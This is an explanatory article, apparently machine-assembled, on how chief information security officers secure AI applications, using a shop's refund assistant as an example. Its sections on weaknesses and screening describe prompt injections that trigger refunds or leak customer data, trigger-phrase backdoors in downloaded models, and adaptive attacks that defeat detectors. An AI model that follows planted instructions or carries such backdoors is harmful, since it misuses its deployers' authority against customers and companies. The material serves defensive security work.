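# What chief information security officers are responsible for in AI applications: protection at runtime and proof of security testing

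## AI applications, their weaknesses and the CISO's job

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive who runs a company's information security. Traditionally the job covered firewalls, access controls, audits and the response to break-ins. Companies have since added AI applications to it. An AI application is software that uses an AI model, and the term covers the model and the instructions, data, tools and code around it. In most business applications the model is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives.

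CISOs became responsible for AI applications partly because these applications handle information that CISOs already had to protect. In TechTarget's *From security to trust*, an article on the changing role, Aaron Weismann, CISO of the nonprofit health system Main Line Health, says the security team owns "the risk to information". Weismann therefore asks every day, for instance, whether the company is letting data out without noticing or whether someone has corrupted a model. The duties that TechTarget lists include vetting AI suppliers, finding AI tools that employees use without approval, planning the response to AI failures and monitoring AI systems in use. Other departments handle accuracy, adoption and ethics, but accuracy can also affect security, since a wrong answer from an AI application can send data or money to the wrong person.

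The other reason is that newer AI applications choose tools and chain several actions together, whereas a traditional web application generally does only what its developers coded. TechTarget's *What CISOs should know about AI runtime security* therefore advises CISOs to think of AI as staff as well as software, because the more people trust an AI, the more damage it can do if subverted. The comparison is useful for deciding how much access to give an AI, but not for predicting its judgement. Most employees would recognise that a stranger's letter ordering them to pay out money did not come from their employer, but a model may fail to make that distinction. Older security tools do not solve the problem. Code scanners miss a corrupted file of instructions to a model, and website firewalls cannot recognise a malicious request in ordinary English.

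### The parts of an AI application

An online shop that sells household goods might use an AI customer support assistant to read customers' email, look up their orders, write replies, and issue refunds of up to 100 euros without human approval. The assistant is an AI agent, which is an AI application that chooses and carries out actions through tools with little or no human approval of each step.

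The model at the centre of the application takes in text and produces text. It comes from a model provider, a company that trains models and supplies them to others. The shop's AI team builds and maintains the application, and wrote the system instructions that set out the assistant's task, its tone and the refund rules. Because the model has no information about this particular shop, the application also searches a store of documents, such as the returns policy and product pages, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A memory holds notes from earlier conversations with each customer.

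The application also has separate tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. To use one, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to the surrounding software, and ordinary code decides whether and how to carry it out. This code also fetches the mail, assembles the text for the model and keeps the logs. It is the only place where the shop can enforce a rule with certainty. The model will usually keep to the 100-euro limit if it is only in the system instructions, but putting the limit in the refund code blocks any larger refund, regardless of the tool call.

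### One request, from email to refund

Suppose a customer writes that a 40-euro kettle arrived broken.

1. The email reaches the support address. Untrusted text enters here, since anyone in the world can write to that address and put anything in the message or its attachments.
2. The code builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It joins the system instructions, a description of the tools, notes from memory, the returns policy and the customer's email.
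3. The model returns a tool call for the customer's order, and the code queries the order database.
4. The code adds the result to the prompt. More untrusted text can enter at this point: the order record includes a delivery note that the customer typed, and the product page may come from an outside seller.
5. The model returns a tool call for a refund of 40 euros. The code checks the amount against the limit and instructs the payment system. An action leaves the application, and money moves.
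6. The model writes a reply and the code sends it, along with whatever information the reply happens to contain. The code also saves a note to memory, which will enter the prompt the next time this customer writes.

By the fifth step, the prompt contains text from both the shop's staff and strangers, and the model uses all of it to choose a tool call. Most of the security problem comes from that mixture and from what the tools can do.

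### The main weaknesses

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a model, directly or inside a document it reads, makes it follow the attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the assistant. For example, a customer with no valid complaint might send an email telling the assistant to pay a refund. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants the text where the application will pick it up. An outside seller could hide an instruction in a product page, and the model might read it weeks later when an honest customer asks about the product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and written by David C, one of its technical directors, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to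 approve it. The two forms overlap when an assistant answers email, and the defence is mostly the same for both.

An image or a sound file can also carry the instruction. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, points out that an injection in an application's memory or document store affects every later session that draws on it. At the shop, one product page containing an injection could influence replies to hundreds of customers.

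Data can leak without an attacker. The order lookup may return two customers with the same name, and the assistant may put the wrong customer's address in its reply. Confidential data can also escape through tool call details or logs, which Respan says deserve the same rules as the reply itself. If a customer pastes a card number into an email and the code copies it into a log that forty engineers can open, the number has leaked, even if no other customer saw it.

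Excessive permissions are a different kind of weakness because they do no harm until something else goes wrong. Security specialists usually call the problem excessive agency, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists its causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The shop could make all three mistakes if its email tool could write to any address instead of only replying to the customer who wrote in, its order lookup used a database account that can also delete orders, and its refunds went out with no check for repeated claims. These choices determine how much the shop loses when the model fails, whether through an attack or a misreading.

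Finally, someone may tamper with the model or another component before the shop installs it. AI teams often download ready-made models or adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a model to a special task. The trade publication SC Media lists third-party models, training data and adapters among the parts that attackers could alter or replace. Such tampering is hard to notice because the application usually keeps working. A doctored model can behave normally until a particular phrase appears, so it will pass routine tests that don't include the phrase. Digital signatures help, but they prove only that the file is the one its publisher released, so they don't protect the shop if the publisher's own copy was bad.

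### Why no patch removes prompt injection

Security teams have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For nearly thirty years, attackers have typed fragments of SQL into web forms. Carelessly written code inserts the fragment into a query, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the customer's input separately. Because the database handles commands and values differently, it treats the input as a value whatever it contains. Once a programmer has corrected the query, no input can exploit that flaw.

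An LLM has no equivalent place to make the correction. It receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The shop's instructions and the stranger's email are both part of that sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to its system instructions, mark the email as data, or add screens that check the text entering or leaving the model. David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have it. They make successful attacks rarer but cannot rule them out, and nobody can list all the inputs that will defeat them, because an attacker can rephrase the same request endlessly.

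David C proposes viewing the problem as one of a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Here, the writer of an email cannot issue refunds, so they try to get the assistant to issue one. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM, on this view, is "inherently confusable". A company therefore has to manage the remaining risk or, if it cannot tolerate that risk, do without an LLM for the task.

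This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof about all future ones. David C mostly words it carefully, saying that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. The difference matters little to a CISO who must decide about a product on sale today. The argument also gives the CISO a way to estimate the damage, because the worst case for an injected application is roughly what would happen if the attacker could use its tools directly. At the shop, the attacker could get refunds of up to 100 euros each, so a thousand successful emails could cost 100,000 euros. The attacker could also get every order record that the lookup can reach.

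SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults followed a decade of breaches. David C fears the same will happen as companies build AI into most of their software, with the added difficulty that no equally complete remedy will follow.

### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026

Many security teams take their list of AI weaknesses from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance. The guidance has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat it as a baseline. The current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP (2026), is dated 3 August and draws on the work of hundreds of specialists.

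Earlier editions were based on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify, according to Respan. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the vote for three quarters. The project chose that split so that a single year of imperfect data could move an entry without overturning the vote. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that all ten categories remained, one under a new name, and eight changed position.

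| 2026 | 2025 | Weakness | How it could appear at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | An email talks the assistant into a refund |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The order lookup can also delete orders |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The AI team installs a doctored adapter |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false text in the document store |
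| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A flood of long emails runs up the model provider's bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant gets the returns period wrong and pays out |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A customer extracts the internal refund rules |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document search returns one customer's file to another |
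| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A web page displays a reply unchecked, and code inside it runs |

Excessive agency rose to third because the vote and the incident data both supported a higher rank. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count cannot confirm it, because the number would also be low if few attackers tried or if databases recorded the leak and not the injection that caused it. The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which voters put near the bottom and the incident data put near the top. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, takes this as a sign that many teams still think of a wrong answer as something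 a person reads, when it may now trigger a tool call.

The ranking is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often each weakness causes harm. Because the method changed between editions, a move of three places reflects changes in both the risk and the counting. A lower rank also doesn't necessarily mean less danger, since improper output handling dropped five places while its scope grew. The project also has links to commercial interests. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, notes that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. These limitations don't undermine the advice that Invicti quotes from the document, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", which agrees with David C's reasoning and does not depend on the incident counts.

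The list's numbering has changed, so "LLM06" in a test report means excessive agency under the 2025 edition and unbounded consumption under the new one. OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, for models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions, and both lists apply to the shop's assistant.

### Build time and runtime

The AI team can find some of these weaknesses while designing and building the application, for example by spotting a database account with too many permissions or comparing a downloaded model with its publisher's signature. Others appear only at runtime, when the application is in use. The shop cannot check future emails in advance, and the application keeps changing after launch as sellers edit their product pages, its memory fills up and the model provider updates the model. Testing at build time therefore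 cannot replace protection at runtime. The team still needs to test, because it does not know whether the protections work if it has never attacked its own assistant.

The AI team usually builds an AI application, but the CISO is responsible for its security. The CISO therefore needs to know what protects each application while it runs, and whether the people who built it tested its security and produced results that someone else can check.

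## Screening what enters and leaves the model

A screen is a check on text entering or leaving a model that can block the text, alter it or flag it for a person to review. Vendors sell screens as "guardrails" or "AI firewalls". *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also uses "guardrail" for access controls and system instructions. A CISO who hears that an application "has guardrails" therefore still has to ask whether anything checks the text, how, and at what point.

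### How screens decide

The simplest screens use fixed rules to find a pattern, such as sixteen digits that could be a card number, and block or mask whatever matches. Rules are fast, anyone can read them, and the same text always gets the same result. They work well when the company can write down exactly what it is looking for, such as the format of a card number. An instruction to a model can take any form, so David C advises being wary of lists of forbidden phrases.

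A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be an attack. The screen flags any text that scores above a threshold the company chooses. Anyone can download Meta's Prompt Guard 2 or a detector from the security vendor Protect AI. Researchers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, timed a classifier from each developer at 0.04 seconds a prompt on a laptop chip (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*).

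A judge is a second LLM with written instructions to decide whether a text is an attack. It can read a whole conversation and apply a policy written in ordinary English, which a small classifier cannot do, but it is slower. The judges that Le and colleagues tested took 1.4 to 5.9 seconds and could give the same prompt different verdicts on different runs. Because a judge is itself an LLM, prompt injection can also work on it.

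An output filter checks what the model produces before it reaches anyone. It can use any of these methods, but fixed rules suit it best because the company often knows what must not leave, such as a password, an internal refund code, or another customer's order number.

### Where a screen can sit

The AI team can put a screen in the application's own code, where the pieces of the prompt are still separate, so the screen can treat a stranger's email more strictly than the shop's returns policy. It can also look things up, such as whether an order number in a reply belongs to the customer who wrote in, and check a tool call before the code carries it out. However, every AI team has to build and update its own screen, and the CISO has to find out for each application whether the team has done so.

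A gateway is a program that relays traffic between a company's applications and its model provider. The security team can run one screen there, keep one log, and change a rule for every application at once. GovTech centralises screening in a similar way, with a judge that serves chatbots across Singapore's public service. But a gateway receives the prompt already assembled, so the screen cannot separate the shop's instructions from the customer's email unless the application labels them. The screen also normally has no access to the order database. The gateway misses traffic that takes another route, such as an assistant inside bought software or an employee's private account with a model provider.

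Cloud providers offer screens for the models they host, such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Using one takes the least work, since the AI team mostly has to switch the service on and choose settings. The service checks only the text that the application submits to it, using general definitions of an attack, and has no information about who is entitled to a refund. The provider may also change the detector without the shop noticing until the number of alarms rises or falls.

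A screen in any of these places may be unable to read part of the traffic. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study from the security vendor Zenity, Fomin (2026) could not test Meta's Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard on attacks that work through an agent's tools, because both accept only conversational text and cannot represent a tool description. Agents also add places that need a screen. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* lists their connections to outside data, internal data, models and other agents. Each screen adds delay and another component to maintain.

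### One email through the screens

Suppose a customer emails the shop to say that a kettle arrived broken, and the email also tells the assistant to include the delivery address from someone else's order in its reply.

The input screen runs first. A fixed rule removes text too small or too pale for a person to read, and a classifier scores the rest. Most of the email is an ordinary complaint, so it scores 0.03, below the threshold of 0.5, and passes. The code then fetches the order record and the product page. Both need the same screening as the email because strangers can write in them, but a team that thinks of input as "what the customer typed" can easily leave them out.

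The model receives all of this and follows the planted instruction. It requests both orders, then a 40-euro refund, and drafts a reply that contains the other customer's address. The output filter then compares every address and order number in the draft with the records of the customer who wrote in. It finds one that does not match them, blocks the reply and raises an alarm.

Here the output filter caught what the input screen missed. It would not have caught a fraudulent refund, because the code pays refunds before the model writes its reply. The shop has to stop such refunds at the tool call, with limits enforced outside the model.

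### Detection, false alarms and precision

Three numbers describe how well a screen performs. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. Vendors usually advertise the true positive rate, but the security team's daily experience depends on precision, which also depends on how common attacks are:

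precision = (true positive rate × attacks) ÷ (true positive rate × attacks + false positive rate × harmless requests)

Suppose a company's AI applications receive 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A screen that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
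|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Alarms in total | 10,940 | 1,949 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 48.7% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, 10,940 alarms a day would take more than 900 hours of work. Catching every attack while keeping the 1% false positive rate would barely raise precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, which would be 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to nearly half. A CISO comparing two products should therefore first ask for the false positive rate and what traffic the vendor measured it on.

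False positives also affect customers. If the shop receives 2,000 emails a day and its screen blocks 1% of the harmless ones, about twenty people with a real complaint get no answer each day. Five independent screens in a row, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would stop nearly 5% of harmless requests.

A company that raises the threshold gets fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), a University of Nottingham study, reports detection at fixed false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

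### How detectors perform on unfamiliar data

The 95% in the example is a high estimate. Published detectors often perform that well on data that resembles their training examples, and several studies from 2026 measured their performance on other data.

Fomin trained classifiers on 18 public collections of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 texts. In the usual test, a classifier is trained on part of every collection and tested on the rest. In a stricter test, it is tested on a collection left out of training entirely. The measure was the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With one base model, it fell from 99.6% in the usual test to 91.2% in the stricter one, and across four base models the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Part of the explanation may be that each collection has a recognisable style. A separate classifier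 correctly identified the collection a text came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector can score well by learning which styles go with attacks, but this does not help it judge text in an unfamiliar style, such as a shop's email.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, University of Portsmouth, 2026) tested three finished products, Protect AI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection, then kept that threshold for other material. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a model into producing what its makers trained it to refuse, the three missed 14%, 1% and 8%. On documents with an inserted instruction that changed the model's task, they missed 69%, 69% and 97%. Even on the collection used to set the thresholds, each missed more than half of the attacks. The samples were small, with 150 task-changing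 instructions, which asked for things like a translation or a reply in code, not for a refund. But the shop does have to worry about instructions inside otherwise normal documents.

On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed a probability of 1% or less of being attacks. A security team that blocked high scores, passed low ones and sent doubtful cases to a person would therefore have sent few of these attacks for review.

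All four of these studies tested Protect AI's detector, so readers can follow how it did from test to test. Akinrele and Gowda ran it inside LLM Guard, a toolkit that packages it with other checks.

| Study | Test material | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas | Jailbreaks | 86% | 1.3% |
| Biswas | Documents with a task-changing instruction | 31% | 40% |
| Fomin | Indirect injections | 8% | 4.2% |
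| Akinrele and Gowda | Conventional injections | 33% | 5% (fixed in advance) |
| Akinrele and Gowda | Injections, among harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 0.3% | 5% (fixed in advance) |
| Le and colleagues | Attacks on public-service chatbots | 40% | 17% |

The thresholds differ, so the rows do not rank the studies or the attacks. But they show that a buyer can learn little from a single detection rate. The detector did well on jailbreaks but worse than chance on Biswas's documents, where it flagged clean texts more often than texts containing an attack.

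A buyer also can't solve the problem by picking the best detector in a published ranking, because Akinrele and Gowda found that the leading method changed with the data. One of the classifiers they trained caught 74% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on familiar material, but only 34%, 35% and 10% on three unfamiliar collections. They had only 694 training prompts, and a commercial product trained on far more might do better. On one collection, a simple word-counting method had the best overall score. The shop would learn more by testing a candidate screen on a few thousand of its own past emails than from any of these rankings.

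### Judges on real chatbot traffic

Judges did better in the Singapore study. Le and colleagues assembled 929 prompts: 770 harmless ones from real public-service chatbots, including some chosen because they resembled attacks, and 159 attacks that an automated red team wrote. GovTech's production judge, which uses one of Google's smaller Gemini models, caught 87% of the attacks with a precision of 82%. The most precise judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, caught 79% with a precision of 98% but took four seconds. Combining several judges helped only a little, and every combination of four did worse than the best three-judge combination within it.

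Those precision figures come from a test in which 17% of the prompts were attacks. The production judge flagged about 30 of the 770 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 3.9%. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, as in the earlier example, that judge's precision would drop from 82% to about 2%. The GPT-5.1 judge flagged about three harmless prompts, so its precision would be near 17%, although three cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably. Both judges might do better in use, because everyday traffic contains fewer deliberately difficult prompts. Le and colleagues tested a judging method they had designed themselves.

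Their result for Amazon's screen calls for more caution. They report that it caught 37% of the attacks with a precision of 7%. Converted into counts, these figures mean that the screen flagged nearly every harmless prompt and missed most attacks, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a fair measure of the product.

A judge's performance also depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fomin gave one model four versions of the task. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of a set of harmless emails, so the shop could not have used it. An AI team that edits its judge's instructions should test the judge again.

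### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

Most of these tests use fixed lists of attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) instead used a program that revised its next attack based on each reply. All but one of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

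They gave a model system instructions containing three secrets, including an access token, and set the attacking program to extract them. They compared nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks:

- no defence at all
- security rules in the system instructions
- an input screen combining fixed patterns with an LLM
- marks around the user's text that label it as data
- instructions ranked by priority
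- security rules repeated before and after the user's text
- an output filter in separate code, which blocked any reply containing part of the system instructions
- all the defences together
- all of them except the output filter

In a first run of 250 attacks on each defence, most seemed to hold. Apart from the undefended model, none gave up everything. In longer runs, every single defence except the output filter eventually lost most or all of the secrets. The input screen failed first, after about 390 attacks, and the repeated security rules lasted longest, at about 2,770. The output filter, alone or with the other defences, let nothing through in 15,000 attempts. (Deep and colleagues give that total, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks that they describe would come to 30,000.)

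The filter had an advantage over the other defences because it only had to find text that the company already knew, rather than recognise an attack. No wording in an email changes the result of comparing two strings. This agrees with David C's advice to rely on safeguards outside the model.

The result of zero leaks is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches. If the model had disclosed a secret in altered form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested only single messages and one narrow task, keeping a secret. The shop can use such a filter to catch access tokens, internal refund rules and card numbers, but not to recognise an undeserved refund, because a refund of 40 euros contains no forbidden text.

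The paper's summary also omits that the weaker defences, which failed individually, did much better in combination, at least over 5,000 attacks. When all of them ran together without the output filter, 23 attacks leaked fragments, but none revealed any of the three secrets in full.

### Attackers who adapt

Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which all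 eight defences against indirect injection failed. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), which proposes screening both inputs and outputs, starts from the same finding and uses an adaptive attacker in its own tests.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources to test whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Their figures therefore do not predict how often a screen will fail against the people who write to a shop. They do show that a near-zero failure rate on a fixed list of attacks does not prove a screen is secure.

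Vendors can retrain their classifiers in response to new attacks. Chen and colleagues found that newly generated attacks cut the detection rate of existing classifiers by roughly 64%, and that adding such attacks to the training data raised it again. A screen therefore needs regular updates, as antivirus software does, and a detection rate from last year may no longer apply.

### Whether screens are worth having

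Critics argue that screens give false confidence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that "AI firewalling" does not usually catch fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on people. Detecting these attacks becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service agent who can give refunds and hears from a customer that an earlier refund never arrived. The customer's claim does not look like an attack, and checking it requires payment records, which a text screen does not have.

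On this argument, the danger is that a company will give its application more access after buying a screen. If the AI team believes that the screen stops injections, it may raise the refund limit to 500 euros or let the email tool write to any address. The screen may then make attacks rarer but each successful one more damaging. This is plausible, and David C's warning about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection is consistent with it, but none of these studies measured whether companies with screens grant their applications more access.

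Supporters can reply that a small classifier takes almost no compute to run and blocks the attacks that need no skill. Biswas's results support this for common jailbreaks, of which the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed only 1%. The classifier's value depends on what share of real attackers copy known prompts, which these studies do not establish either.

The better argument for screens is that even one too weak to block an attack can reveal that someone is trying. An attacker usually has to try several versions before one works, as David C points out, and in the test by Deep and colleagues even the weakest single defence held for hundreds of attempts. If attempts were independent, a screen that catches only 30% of them would have about a 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten attempts. The true figure would be lower because real attempts resemble one another, and an attacker who has practised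 on another system may need only one attempt. The security team has to group alarms by sender or source to benefit, because a single alarm is probably false.

A screen can automatically block known text in the model's outputs, because its mistakes there are few and easy to check. When it screens inputs for attacks, it is usually better to have it flag them than block them, since it raises too many false alarms and misses too many attacks to determine whether a customer gets an answer. Neither use changes the worst case, so the CISO should set the assistant's permissions as if the input screen were switched off.

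## Limiting what the application can do

Limiting an application means using ordinary code outside the model to control which actions are possible. The 100-euro cap in the shop's refund code is one such limit. Limits are designed on the assumption that an attack has already worked, whereas screens are meant to stop it from fooling the model or to catch the results, and work only if they detect something in the text.

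Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The shop's assistant cannot fully meet this standard because its job is to pay refunds to strangers based on what they write. The shop can still limit the worst outcome to one it can tolerate.

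### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task needs. To apply it, the AI team lists the assistant's tasks and the data and actions each one requires, then removes all other access. For example, to answer "where is my parcel?", the assistant needs the status of one customer's orders, but not card details or permission to change anything. The team therefore gives it a database account that can only read the few fields that replies use.

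Tools need to be limited in the same way. The shop can replace a general email tool with a "reply to this customer" tool and have the code fill in the address from the customer's account. Similarly, if the standard command for finding files can also run programs, for example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the agent a replacement that only finds files. They also recommend that an agent's access never exceed that of the person using it. The shop's customers may see only their own orders, so an assistant working for one customer should have access only to that customer's orders.

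### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

An AI team in a hurry may let the assistant use the website's database account, or a key that an engineer created for testing. The assistant then has every permission of that account or key, and the logs cannot show whether the assistant or the website read a record. If the assistant has its own account, the security team can set its permissions separately and withdraw them in an emergency without shutting down the website.

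A credential is the digital key that proves an identity. A password in a configuration file works for anyone who obtains it until somebody changes it, whereas a short-lived credential expires by itself. At the shop, the process could work like this:

1. The customer signs in. Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so the assistant answers an emailed refund request with a link to the sign-in page.
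2. The code asks the shop's identity service for a token, a credential that names the assistant, the customer and the permitted actions.
3. The code attaches the token to each tool call. The model never receives it, so no reply can reveal it.
4. The order database and the refund service check the token and refuse anything it does not cover.
5. The token expires after fifteen minutes.

Naming the customer in the token reduces the "confused deputy" problem that David C describes, because it removes the assistant's authority over other people's orders, which an attacker could otherwise misuse. The token's short lifetime protects only against theft, because an injection acts during the session, while the token is still valid.

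### Checking every tool call

Suppose the model requests a refund of 40 euros on order 5512. Before paying, the code checks that the assistant may use the refund tool, that the order belongs to the customer named in the token, that the customer paid at least 40 euros for it and has not already been refunded, and that the customer's refunds this month stay within the cap. It then pays, refuses, or passes the request to an employee.

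Every fact in these checks comes from the token or the shop's own records. A rule that relied on a value the model fills in, such as "damage confirmed: yes", would add no protection, because a prompt injection could make the model fill in that value too.

Writing the rules for an agent with dozens of tools is a lot of work. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which people write them and others in which a second LLM derives them from the user's request. *Progent* (2025), a research system that restricts tools and the values passed to them, can have an LLM update the restrictions after each tool call. That LLM reads the result of the call, so untrusted text can reach the component that sets the limits. For an assistant that handles money, it is safer for a person to set the cap and for code to hold it fixed.

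### Human approval

The code can require a person's approval for actions that are useful but too risky to automate. For example, if the assistant requests a 300-euro refund, the code stores the exact tool call and shows an employee the order, the price, the delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds. These details should come from the shop's records, because a model compromised by prompt injection could write a summary that misleads the employee. If the employee approves the refund, the code runs the stored call without using the model again.

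Approval fails when people stop paying attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions and that people do not read requests they find annoying. Their paper does not measure how often this happens. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), adds that attackers can use social engineering on the reviewer. Even a careful reviewer can miss an attack if, for example, the data leaving the company is hidden in characters that the screen does not display.

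Human approval works better when fewer requests need it. If the shop's 2,000 emails a day include 100 refund requests, an employee who spends two minutes on each will work for more than three hours, and almost all the claims will be honest. If only requests above the cap need approval and there are five of them, the reviews take ten minutes. The shop should therefore require approval only for rare, expensive actions and keep an absolute limit that no approval can override.

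### The largest loss from one injection

Comparing the largest possible loss from one successful injection under two versions of the assistant shows the effect of these measures. In this example, the shop has 200,000 customers on file, its payment account holds 250,000 euros, and each exposed customer record costs the shop 5 euros in notices, support and legal work.

In the broad version, the assistant's database account can read every customer's orders. The refund tool can pay any amount to any card, the email tool can send to any address, and there is no limit on the model's tool calls. One injection could empty the payment account and send out every record.

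In the narrow version, the token restricts the assistant to the customer who is signed in. Refunds go only to the card used for the purchase, never exceed the price, and need an employee's approval once a customer's total refunds pass 100 euros in a month. Replies go only to the signed-in customer. That customer has bought goods worth 900 euros within the returns period.

| | Broad access | Narrow access | Narrow access, and the employee wrongly approves |
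|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | €250,000 | €100 | €900 |
| Customer records exposed | 200,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of exposed records | €1,000,000 | €5 | €5 |
| Largest loss | €1,250,000 | €105 | €905 |

The narrow version reduces the largest loss by a factor of nearly 12,000. The 5-euro figure is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because the loss still falls from 250,000 euros to 100 when records are left out entirely. A screen cannot match this reduction. If one stopped 95% of injections and each of the rest caused the largest loss, the broad version would still lose an average of 62,500 euros per attempted injection.

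An attacker also has less to gain from the narrow version. An outside seller who hides an instruction in a product page could trigger a refund, but the money would go to the honest customer's card. The one exposed record in the table is a conservative count, since the reply can go only to the person whose record it is.

The cap applies to each customer separately, and an attacker can repeat the attack from other accounts, so the shop also needs a limit across all customers. If the shop normally pays 100 refunds a day averaging 40 euros, a daily limit of 5,000 euros, after which an employee has to handle further refunds, would rarely delay anyone. An attacker could deliberately use up the limit and make honest customers wait, but that costs the shop far less than unlimited refunds.

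The calculation covers only money and records, so it leaves out what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a "screenshot attack", in which someone gets a company's chatbot to say something embarrassing and publishes it.

### Isolating the place where code runs

Some agents write and run programs, for example to analyse sales figures. A program can do anything its environment permits, so a list of allowed tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do if it can run code. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, a separate environment with its own temporary files, no passwords and no network connections except those the task needs. The system deletes the sandbox when the task ends.

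Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to an agent that answers questions about a company database by writing code. The sandbox prevents the code from altering the company's live systems or sending data to an outside server, without making the agent less useful. The sandbox does not stop confidential data from appearing in the agent's answer, because the agent needs the data to do its job, so database permissions have to address that risk.

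The shop's assistant doesn't need to run code written by a model, so the AI team should leave that ability out. It must open customers' attachments, though, and the program that reads them should run in a sandbox because a damaged or malicious file may trigger a flaw in that program.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

The measures so far limit what a model can do after an injection. An AI team can also design the application so that untrusted text has little influence on the next action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs.

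| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Alter the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
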